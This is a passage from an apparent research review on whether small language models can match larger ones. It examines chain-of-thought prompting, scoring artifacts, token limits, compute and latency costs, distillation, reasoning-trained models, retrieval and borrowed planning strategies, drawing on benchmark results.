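Without worked examples, the new prompt raised accuracy by 31 points under the main scoring program and by 19 under the second. At least 12 of the 31 points therefore came from how the program found the answers. The remaining 19 may reflect better reasoning, but the prompt also changed the answer format, so the experiment can't separate the two.

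The same study shows that a flawed answer key can distort scores. In the researchers' first version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, option A was correct for all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B Microsoft model, scored between 99.6% and 100% on the 238 questions used in the main comparison. The researchers then shuffled the options, corrected the prompts and reran the test on all 500 questions. This time the model scored between 0.6% and 10.0%, below the 23.8% it would have scored by always choosing A.

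### Replies that reach the token limit

A token limit affects CoT more than direct prompting because CoT replies are longer, and it most affects models that reason at length. Manik and Wang allowed 512 tokens per reply on GSM8K. Phi-4-Reasoning gave no readable final answer to 96–98% of the questions and scored 4.2% with the plain prompt. When a more lenient program searched the whole reply for a likely answer, the score rose to 45.4%. The replies averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 512 tokens, so most of them probably ended before the model reached its conclusion.

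This can also distort comparisons between model sizes. With few-shot CoT, Qwen3-8B scored 81.9% on the same benchmark and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 2.1%, although Phi's score rose to 50.8% with the lenient program. The true difference in mathematical ability could be smaller still, because even a lenient program can't find an answer that the model had no room to write.

Higher token limits don't always solve the problem. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with built-in reasoning switched on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, and the models averaged 85.5% on MATH-500. The average fell to 51.7% when the researchers counted only the first 3,072 tokens of each output. Ordinary CoT reached 90.2% with this lower limit.

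### What the extra tokens cost

A small model that reasons may write a hundred times as many tokens as a large one that answers directly. The computation for each question is roughly

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

where the tokens include both the question and the reply. For a question of 200 tokens, a 70B model that gives a 5-token answer processes 205 tokens and needs about 29 trillion operations. An 8B model can process 205 × 70 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,794 tokens with the same computation. The question takes up 200 of them, which leaves about 1,600 for reasoning.

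In the test by Zhan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 520 tokens per CoT reply to medical questions. With a 200-token question, such a reply would take about 40% of the computation of the 70B model's direct answer, so the 8B model would save computation if CoT let it match the 70B model answering directly. If the 70B model also used CoT, with a reply of the same length, it would need about 3.5 times the computation of its direct answer. A buyer has to decide whether the larger model's extra accuracy with CoT is worth that increase.

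The break-even point depends on the question and on the price of each model:

- A longer prompt favours the small model, because the large one has to process it too. With 2,000 tokens of documents and question, the small model breaks even at about 15,500 tokens of reasoning.
- Commercial prices may favour it less than the operation count suggests. At the 20 and 90 cents per million tokens that Erdil cites for Llama 3 8B and 70B, the larger model costs 4.5 times as much per token instead of 8.75 times. If those prices apply to both reading and writing, the small model breaks even at about 720 tokens.
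- Repeated sampling uses up the budget quickly. Three replies of 520 tokens fit within it if the model processes the question only once. Self-consistency with five replies would cost about 1.6 times as much as the 70B model's direct answer.

The formula also leaves out attention, which fetches information from earlier tokens. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kinetics* that the work attention requires grows with the square of the reply's length, and that small models reduce it only a little. Qwen3 0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory to hold 32,000 tokens of text, almost three times as much as its parameters take up. Qwen3 32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text.

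When the researchers included this overhead, a 14B model was more accurate on AIME, a mathematics competition, than 4B and 8B models using the same resources. They recommend using available resources for a larger model first, up to about 14B, and only then for longer reasoning or more attempts. For Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the threshold was 7B. These problems require thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the thresholds may not apply to short specialist questions. But attention adds to the resources needed for any long reply, so the break-even point in the 8B example is actually below 1,600 tokens.

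### Waiting for the answer

Two set-ups that need the same computation can take very different amounts of time to answer, because a model writes one token after another. At the speeds Erdil cites, 400 tokens a second for the 8B model and 150 for the 70B, the small model needs four seconds to write 1,600 tokens, while the large one writes its five-token answer in about 0.03 seconds. The small model could write only 13 tokens in that time, so it can hardly reason if it has to answer as fast as the large one.

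Measured times can also differ from those expected from parameter counts. Manik and Wang ran Gemma 4 E4B, which has 8.0B parameters, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 25.2B but uses only 3.8B per token. By the formula, the second model should need no more computation per token than the first. But it took 7–11 seconds per question, compared with about four for E4B, and used more than three times as much memory.

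On a weighted average of four general benchmarks, the smaller model, E4B, scored 75.8% with its best prompt, few-shot CoT, and the larger 26B-A4B scored 77.6% with its best, a plain prompt. The difference was not statistically significant, and E4B had about half the delay. Prompting contributed little to this near-match, since E4B scored 75.1% even with the plain prompt.

### Prompting methods on equal budgets

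A method that makes a model write more should also beat simpler ways of using the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with self-consistency at equal token counts. It tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. No method reliably beat self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse.

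The 1.5B and 3B models used plan-and-solve on both benchmarks. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of self-consistency with the same amount of compute. In all four cases, it scored 0.6 to 3.3 points lower than a single plain CoT reply and used a few more tokens. With only 150 questions, differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no sign that planning helps small models more than ordinary CoT does.

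All ten significant losses came from methods in which a model judges or rewrites its own work. In one of these methods, the model wrote eight solutions and then picked the one it judged best. Taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the 1.5B model, but only by 2.0 and 1.3 points for the 7B model. The smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time. Prompts that rely on self-criticism may therefore be least suitable for the weakest models.

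Mirzaei's results also show how far repeated sampling can make up for size (accuracies in per cent):

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one reply | 70.1 | 84.4 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K, most common of 16 | 80.9 | 89.0 | 93.4 |
| MATH-500, one reply | 44.1 | 55.7 | 67.9 |
| MATH-500, most common of 16 | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.4 |

The 1.5B model with 16 replies still trailed a single reply from the 7B model by 9 points on GSM8K and 12 on MATH-500, and it used more than three times as much computation, counting only the tokens the models wrote. The 3B model roughly matched a single reply from the 7B model but used about seven times the computation, so anyone able to run the 7B model would have done better to use it. Both tests consist of mathematics problems, where written steps help most, so small models are unlikely to do better on factual questions.

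Some of this computation is avoidable because many questions don't need several replies. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested small models that always sampled five replies. An ideal rule that sampled more only when it helped would have been more accurate in all 12 test cases, with 23–30% of the computation. No real system has such a rule, because it would need to know in advance which questions will benefit. A practical version, based on signals from the model's first reply, used 36–79% less computation.

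Letting a model reason longer also does little to improve its accuracy on multiple-choice questions once it reasons at all. Preet and colleagues raised the reasoning allowance of several commercial models from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. The models used at most a fifth of the larger allowance.

Studies that don't give each method the same amount of computation can make an elaborate method look better than it is. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally*, Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues (2026) had small models examine each question from three perspectives and combine the results, which takes at least 13 extra calls to a model. They compared this only with direct answers. On puzzles about seven people swapping objects, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano rose from 17.6% to 85.6% after one round. But the direct prompt had given it no room to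 write out the swaps, and ordinary CoT might have produced much of the same gain with a fraction of the computation.

Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a chain-of-thought baseline or compare methods using equal computation. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, their full method lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score from 31.7% to 28.6%. In a separate 83-question test, increasing the number of rounds from one to nine raised the total cost from $0.16 to $3.79, with no significant gain beyond four rounds.

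### A fair test of "small matches large"

A tester can avoid most of these problems with a few precautions:

1. **Prompts.** Give both models the same set of prompts, with several wordings of each. Report the like-for-like gap for every prompt, and choose each model's best prompt on separate questions. Both models need an equally thorough search, because size is a poor guide to how sensitive a model is to wording. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relationship between the two in ten models of 1B to 7.6B.
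2. **Direct answers.** Measure both requested and forced answers, and report the share of long requested answers for each model. If that costs too much, use each baseline for half of the questions, as Ariel and colleagues suggest for small trials.
3. **Scoring.** State how many options are correct and where the answer should go. Apply one scoring rule to every reply, and ask again if it finds no answer. Preet and colleagues allowed up to three attempts and took the last valid answer in each reply, so that a letter from the middle of the reasoning would not count. Keep the full replies and have a person check a sample from each model and prompt.
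4. **Answer key.** Shuffle the options and check that the key still matches them. Report what a program that always picks the same letter would score.
5. **Length.** Set the token limit high enough that few replies reach it, and report how many do for each model and prompt.
6. **Cost.** Record the tokens, time and price per question. Include self-consistency at the same cost, and the larger model with a short reasoning prompt.
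7. **Definition of a match.** Compare the models question by question, and decide beforehand how small the gap must be. A gap that is not statistically significant is not enough, especially on a short test. Mirzaei's 150 questions could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points. If other tests have similar variation, narrowing the margin of error to two points either way would take about 1,000 questions.

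## What narrows the gap when prompting is not enough?

Further training can give a small model facts and reasoning practice that a prompt can't. A search system can supply missing facts while the model answers, and a stronger model can write a procedure for it to follow. All of these can raise a small model's score, sometimes by far more than chain-of-thought prompting does, but several of them help larger models too.

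### Training on a larger model's answers

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, Lin and colleagues used outputs from the 123B Mistral Large to teach three 8B models about industrial maintenance.

The researchers started without any existing questions. They took the names of 54 kinds of equipment, 66 sensors and 59 failure modes from ISO standards and inserted them into 23 question templates. A large model ranked the possible answers to each question. The best-ranked answers became correct options in different versions of the question, and the worst-ranked became wrong options. Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 then voted on the answer. Finally, Mistral Large wrote out its reasoning in response to a standard, an expert and an inductive prompt, and the researchers kept the reasoning only if it led to the agreed answer. This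 gave them about 6,000 training examples for each type of prompt.

They tested the models on the 2,667 maintenance questions of FailureSensorIQ:

| | Before training | After training | Best style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1% | 51.1% | Standard |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 49.4% | Inductive |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 40.8% | Expert |

The trained Llama 8B scored about the same as its teacher (50.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (51.3%). But the comparison with the 405B model is another crossed comparison. Lin and colleagues list its score as a CoT result, although it is identical to the direct score in the original benchmark study, where CoT raised it to 55.6%. The trained Llama 8B is 4.5 points below that CoT score, Ministral is 6.2 points below it, and Granite is 14.7 points below it.

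No style of reasoning was better overall. The three models averaged 44.4% with standard reasoning, 44.7% with expert reasoning and 44.6% with inductive reasoning. The paper's list of prompts swaps the expert and inductive labels, so it is not certain which of those two scores belongs to which prompt.

### How much did the small models learn?

The untrained models often ticked several options, which counts as wrong. Lin and colleagues break down the answers by type, so it is possible to separate how often a model chose exactly one option from how often that one option was correct (in per cent):

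| | Chose one option, before | After | Correct when choosing one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 | 82.3 | 56.8 | 62.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.3 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 65.4 |

Training made all three models choose a single option more often and made those single answers 5 to 10 points more accurate. If Ministral had chosen one option as often as it did after training, but had been right only as often as before, it would have scored about 46%. Roughly 19 of its 23 points of improvement therefore came from choosing one option more often. By the same estimate, this accounts for about 60% of the improvement for Llama and 64% for Granite. The large models were still more accurate when they chose one option, at 66.5% for the 405B model and 68.6% for Mistral Large.

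Another experiment in the study also suggests that the starting scores were too low. On 500 of the same questions, with no examples in the prompt, untrained Ministral got 43.6% right and untrained Granite got 37.4%. Measured from those scores, training added about six points for Ministral and three for Granite.

The written reasoning contributed little on average. The three models Lin and colleagues trained averaged 44.4% when trained on Mistral Large's answers with the reasoning and 43.6% when trained on the answers alone. Without the reasoning, Llama fell from 51.1% to 45.9% and Granite from 38.1% to 33.0%, but Ministral rose from 44.0% to 51.8%, the highest score of any trained model in the study. Pairing the reasoning with wrong answers lowered scores far more, with Granite falling to 14.3%.

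Direct prompting gave the trained models their best score in six of the nine combinations of model and training style, so they usually did not need a reasoning prompt. However, changing the option letters or rephrasing the questions still lowered the trained Llama's score by an average of 19 points and Ministral's by 14.

The students may also have learned some of the teacher's mistakes. An automatic fact-checker reviewed 700 examples and found support in trusted sources for only 70.8% of Mistral Large's factual claims.

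The training material has to suit the field. Constantinides and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, on 113,000 general questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on the maintenance questions fell from 36% to 29%, and they suggest it had lost some of its earlier knowledge.

### When long reasoning makes small models worse

Distillation can backfire when the teacher's reasoning is very long. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models of 0.5B to 14B parameters on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason. These solutions were up to 16,384 tokens long and included passages where DeepSeek-R1 checked its work or tried another approach.

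Gemma 3 1B started at 24% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and lost about three-quarters of that after training on 8,000 examples. With more training it recovered only partly, reaching 15% after 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5 0.5B also ended below its starting accuracy, falling from 14% to 11%. Qwen2.5 1.5B needed 32,000 examples to slightly exceed its starting accuracy.

Qwen2.5 14B's score fell much less, from 50% to 45% after 8,000 examples. It was well above its original level after 16,000 and reached 66% after 32,000. The 7B version scored 53% with the same 32,000 examples, although its replies were longer. On this evidence, training on long reasoning can widen the gap between small and large models.

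Luo and colleagues argue that small models pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. In the Qwen models, the share of replies with signs of self-checking rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 training examples. Such replies were around 2,000 tokens longer in the 1.5B and 3B models, which gave errors more chances to build up. As a rough illustration, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without error 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%. A model that corrects its mistakes can do better, but the small models often repeated theirs.

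The researchers also used sums of 5 to 15 simple operations to separate this effect from mathematical knowledge. After 8,000 examples, the average reply from Qwen2.5 7B grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and the model's accuracy fell by 30%.

Lin and colleagues used a similar number of examples without such losses, but their models were larger, their subject was different and their examples were at most 2,048 tokens long. They also left the model's original parameters alone and trained a small add-on, whereas Luo and colleagues adjusted all the parameters. When Lin and colleagues tried adjusting all of them, Llama 8B's score fell to between 8% and 11%, and more than 40% of its answers were invalid. Some of the losses that Luo and colleagues measured may therefore come from the training method rather than the length of the reasoning.

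### Models already trained to reason

Most organisations don't need to do this training themselves, because developers release models with built-in reasoning. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open-weight models, from 0.5B to 671B parameters, on 326,100 medical questions, mostly from Chinese doctors' exams at four levels of seniority. The top ten models were all reasoning-trained. Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) averaged 73.1% and beat Llama 3.1 405B, a model 29 times its size.

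Only 453 of the questions were in English, and the comparison looks quite different there (accuracies in per cent):

| | Chinese exams | US licensing exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 81.5 | 95.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | 72.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.1 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.0 | 95.0 |

Phi-4-Reasoning led Llama 405B by 20 points in Chinese but only half a point in English. Llama's weakness in Chinese probably accounts for part of the larger gap, though Microsoft also built Phi-4 mainly for English. The English comparison is still like-for-like, since the 14B Phi-4 and the 405B Llama had the same five worked examples with reasoning. But both scored near 100%, so the test could show little difference between them. The questions have also been public for years, and Bi and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen them in training.

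The method of extracting answers can't explain a 20-point lead. The program looked for a phrase such as "the answer is B" and, if it found none, took the first valid letter. Taking the first valid letter misread many replies in other studies, but here the program used such fallbacks for only 1.3% of replies from Phi-4-Reasoning and a similar model, and for 5.3% of those from the Llama 3 family. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage, so it may have understated their lead.

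How much reasoning training itself contributes is harder to determine. Phi-4 came out about five months after Llama 3.1 and was trained on different data. The study's main results don't compare Phi-4 with and without reasoning training. Bi and colleagues report that reasoning-trained models lead general-purpose ones by 20 to 40 points, but they count Qwen3 as general-purpose even though it can reason at length before answering. If that feature was on, the token limit may have cut off many of Qwen3's replies.

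The published percentages also suggest that the models did not all answer the same US exam questions. Scores such as 95.5% and 97.0% fit a test of 200 questions, but the 82.09% scored by QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, fits 374 questions and not 200. Phi-4-Reasoning and Llama 405B appear to have taken the same 200-question version, with 191 and 190 correct answers.

The maintenance benchmark allows a cleaner test, because DeepSeek trained two Llama models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Constantinides and colleagues tested both versions with direct prompts:

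| | Ordinary version | Reasoning-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 44.6% |

Reasoning training added about three points at each size and left the gap between the two models unchanged. A 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way scored 34.0%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B scored 38.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.1%, the same as Mistral Large. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini had the two highest scores, but the company has not published their sizes.

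Reasoning training probably helps less here because the questions depend so much on particular facts. Bi and colleagues had AI models classify the errors that models made on their medical test. Missing knowledge accounted for 42% of errors by reasoning-trained models and 35% of errors by the others. The classification is rough, but it fits the idea that reasoning training doesn't fill gaps in knowledge.

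### Searching for missing facts

Constantinides and colleagues tested retrieval, which adds search results to the prompt, on five Llama models. They gave the models an agent, a program that lets a model choose its own searches and read the results before it answers. The agent could search Wikipedia and arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and ran two or three searches per question.

Accuracy fell from 55.83% to 48.44% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 41.69% to 37.57% for the 70B model, and from 40.04% to 37.05% for the 8B model. Only Llama 4 Scout improved, and only slightly.

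Constantinides and colleagues conclude that these sources mostly did not contain the answers, so the models had to reason from their existing knowledge. Wikipedia may explain how a fuel filter works without mentioning which sensor an ISO table associates with a blockage. The agent also produced more badly formatted answers, which may explain part of the loss.

*Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, shows that retrieval can work much better with closely matched material. The researchers collected about 22,500 papers and abstracts on radiation and cancer biology. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used them to write 16,680 multiple-choice questions, along with its reasoning for each one but not the final answer. Eight models with 1.1B to 14B parameters then answered questions with no retrieved material, with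 passages from the papers, or with GPT-4.1's reasoning on related questions.

The most useful test was a study guide written by radiation specialists, because GPT-4.1 had not written its reasoning for those questions. Some of the accuracies on its 335 text-only questions, in per cent, were:

| | No retrieval | Passages from papers | GPT-4.1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 8.9 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
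| SmolLM3 3B | 37.7 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 56.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 |

The retrieved reasoning helped seven of the eight models, and SmolLM3 3B overtook all the larger ones. However, the reasoning lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 12 points, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the original papers. On the 189 questions that needed no mathematics, all eight models scored highest with the retrieved reasoning, and Llama 3 8B rose from 75.7% to 80.4%. The reasoning may have given Llama 3 8B useful facts but distracted it when it had to calculate.

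Gokdemir and colleagues report that several of the small models outscored GPT-4. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4's score came from earlier work in which it had no access to their material. Their results tables don't include GPT-4's score, so the size of the lead is unclear. They also prepared the reasoning in three formats and reported each model's result with the format that scored best on the exam, which slightly favours this method.

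The gains were larger still on their own 16,680 questions, where TinyLlama rose from 17.6% to 71.0%. But GPT-4.1 had written its reasoning about those same questions, and a detailed discussion of the options could reveal the final answer even without stating it.

### Solved examples for maintenance questions

Retrieval of this kind also works for maintenance. Before training their models, Lin and colleagues tried adding solved examples to the prompt. In one version, maintenance specialists chose five examples with reasoning. In another, a program searched the roughly 6,000 expert-style examples from Mistral Large for the ones most similar to each question. On the 500 sampled questions, the Llama 3.1 models had these accuracies, in per cent:

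| | No examples | Five from specialists | 20 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 44.0 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 70B | 49.8 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| 405B | 50.2 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| *Gap between 405B and 8B* | 6.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

Five good examples raised the 8B model's score by 11 points, and 20 retrieved examples raised it by 15, above the 51.1% it reached through training. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but they differ by more than the sample's margin of error of about four points. Part of the gain may again come from showing the model that each question has one answer.

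The 8B model given 20 examples scores almost nine points higher than the 405B model given none. When both are given examples, the gap hardly changes, because examples help the larger models nearly as much. The other two 8B models gained less. With 20 examples, Ministral reached 55.0% and Granite only 41.8%.

### Borrowed procedures

A stronger model can also give a weaker one a better way of working. Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, had OpenAI's o1 write a general strategy for Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, and gave it to the cheaper o1-mini. The strategy described the task, its rules, a sequence of steps and likely mistakes. On 50 puzzles, the success rates were:

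| | First attempt | After up to four more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 30% | 68% |
| o1-mini with a strategy from o1 (average of three) | 46% | 90% |
| o1-mini with a handwritten strategy | 98% | 100% |
| o1 | 88% | 100% |

The researchers' own strategy was far better than any of o1's. It had the model put all the blocks on the table first and then build the required stack, which takes more moves than necessary but is hard to get wrong. The extra attempts require a program that can recognise a wrong solution. Such a program is easy to write for a puzzle, but nobody has one for a new maintenance question.

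Planning can also improve through training. Vetzler, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, trained Granite 3.1 8B on about 122,000 plans for mathematics and programming problems. One model writes a plan, and the same model or another one then solves the problem with it. On the MATH benchmark, the accuracies were:

| | 8B model solves | 70B model solves |
|---|---|---|
| CoT, no separate plan | 49.3% | 67.2% |
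| Plan from the untrained 8B model | 49.6% | 65.8% |
| Plan from the untrained 70B model | 53.2% | 70.2% |
| Plan from the trained 8B model | 60.6% | 73.1% |

An untrained 8B model gained almost nothing from its own plans, and plan-and-solve prompts had similarly added little to CoT in other tests. The trained model wrote better plans than an untrained model almost nine times its size. Its plans also narrowed the gap between the 8B and 70B solvers from 17.9 points to 12.5, but the 8B model still didn't reach the 70B model's CoT score.

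Neither Borro and colleagues nor Vetzler and colleagues tested domain question answering. A strategy for maintenance questions could include an instruction to compare what each sensor measures, but it would not contain the entries of an ISO table unless someone added them.

### What each option costs

| | Data | Skill | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a larger model's answers | About 6,000 generated examples | Model training, plus specialists to design the questions | Many requests to large models, then under an hour on two data-centre graphics cards |
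| Choosing a reasoning-trained model | None | Installation and testing | Longer replies to every question |
| Retrieval | Documents or solved examples that closely match the questions | Building and maintaining a search system | A longer prompt for every question |
| A strategy from a stronger model | A description of the task and a solved example | Little, or a specialist's time to write a better one | One request to the stronger model and a somewhat longer prompt |
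| A trained planner | About 122,000 plans | Model training | Four data-centre graphics cards, then an extra plan for every question |

Most of the cost of training comes at the start, and training does not lengthen later prompts or replies. Lin and colleagues generated their examples from lists of machines, sensors and failures, so a plant could use an outside model as the teacher without sending it any operating data. They recommend starting with training on answers alone, because producing the reasoning adds to the cost and does not help every model.

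Retrieval and long reasoning add computation to every question. By the earlier estimate, an 8B model can process about 1,600 extra tokens before it needs more computation than a 70B model that answers a 200-token question directly. Five short examples may fit within that limit, but 20 examples with written reasoning probably won't. In the second case, a plant with enough memory for the 70B model could use less computation by having it answer directly. However, in Lin and colleagues' sample, the 70B model's direct answers were right only 49.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the 8B model with 20 examples.
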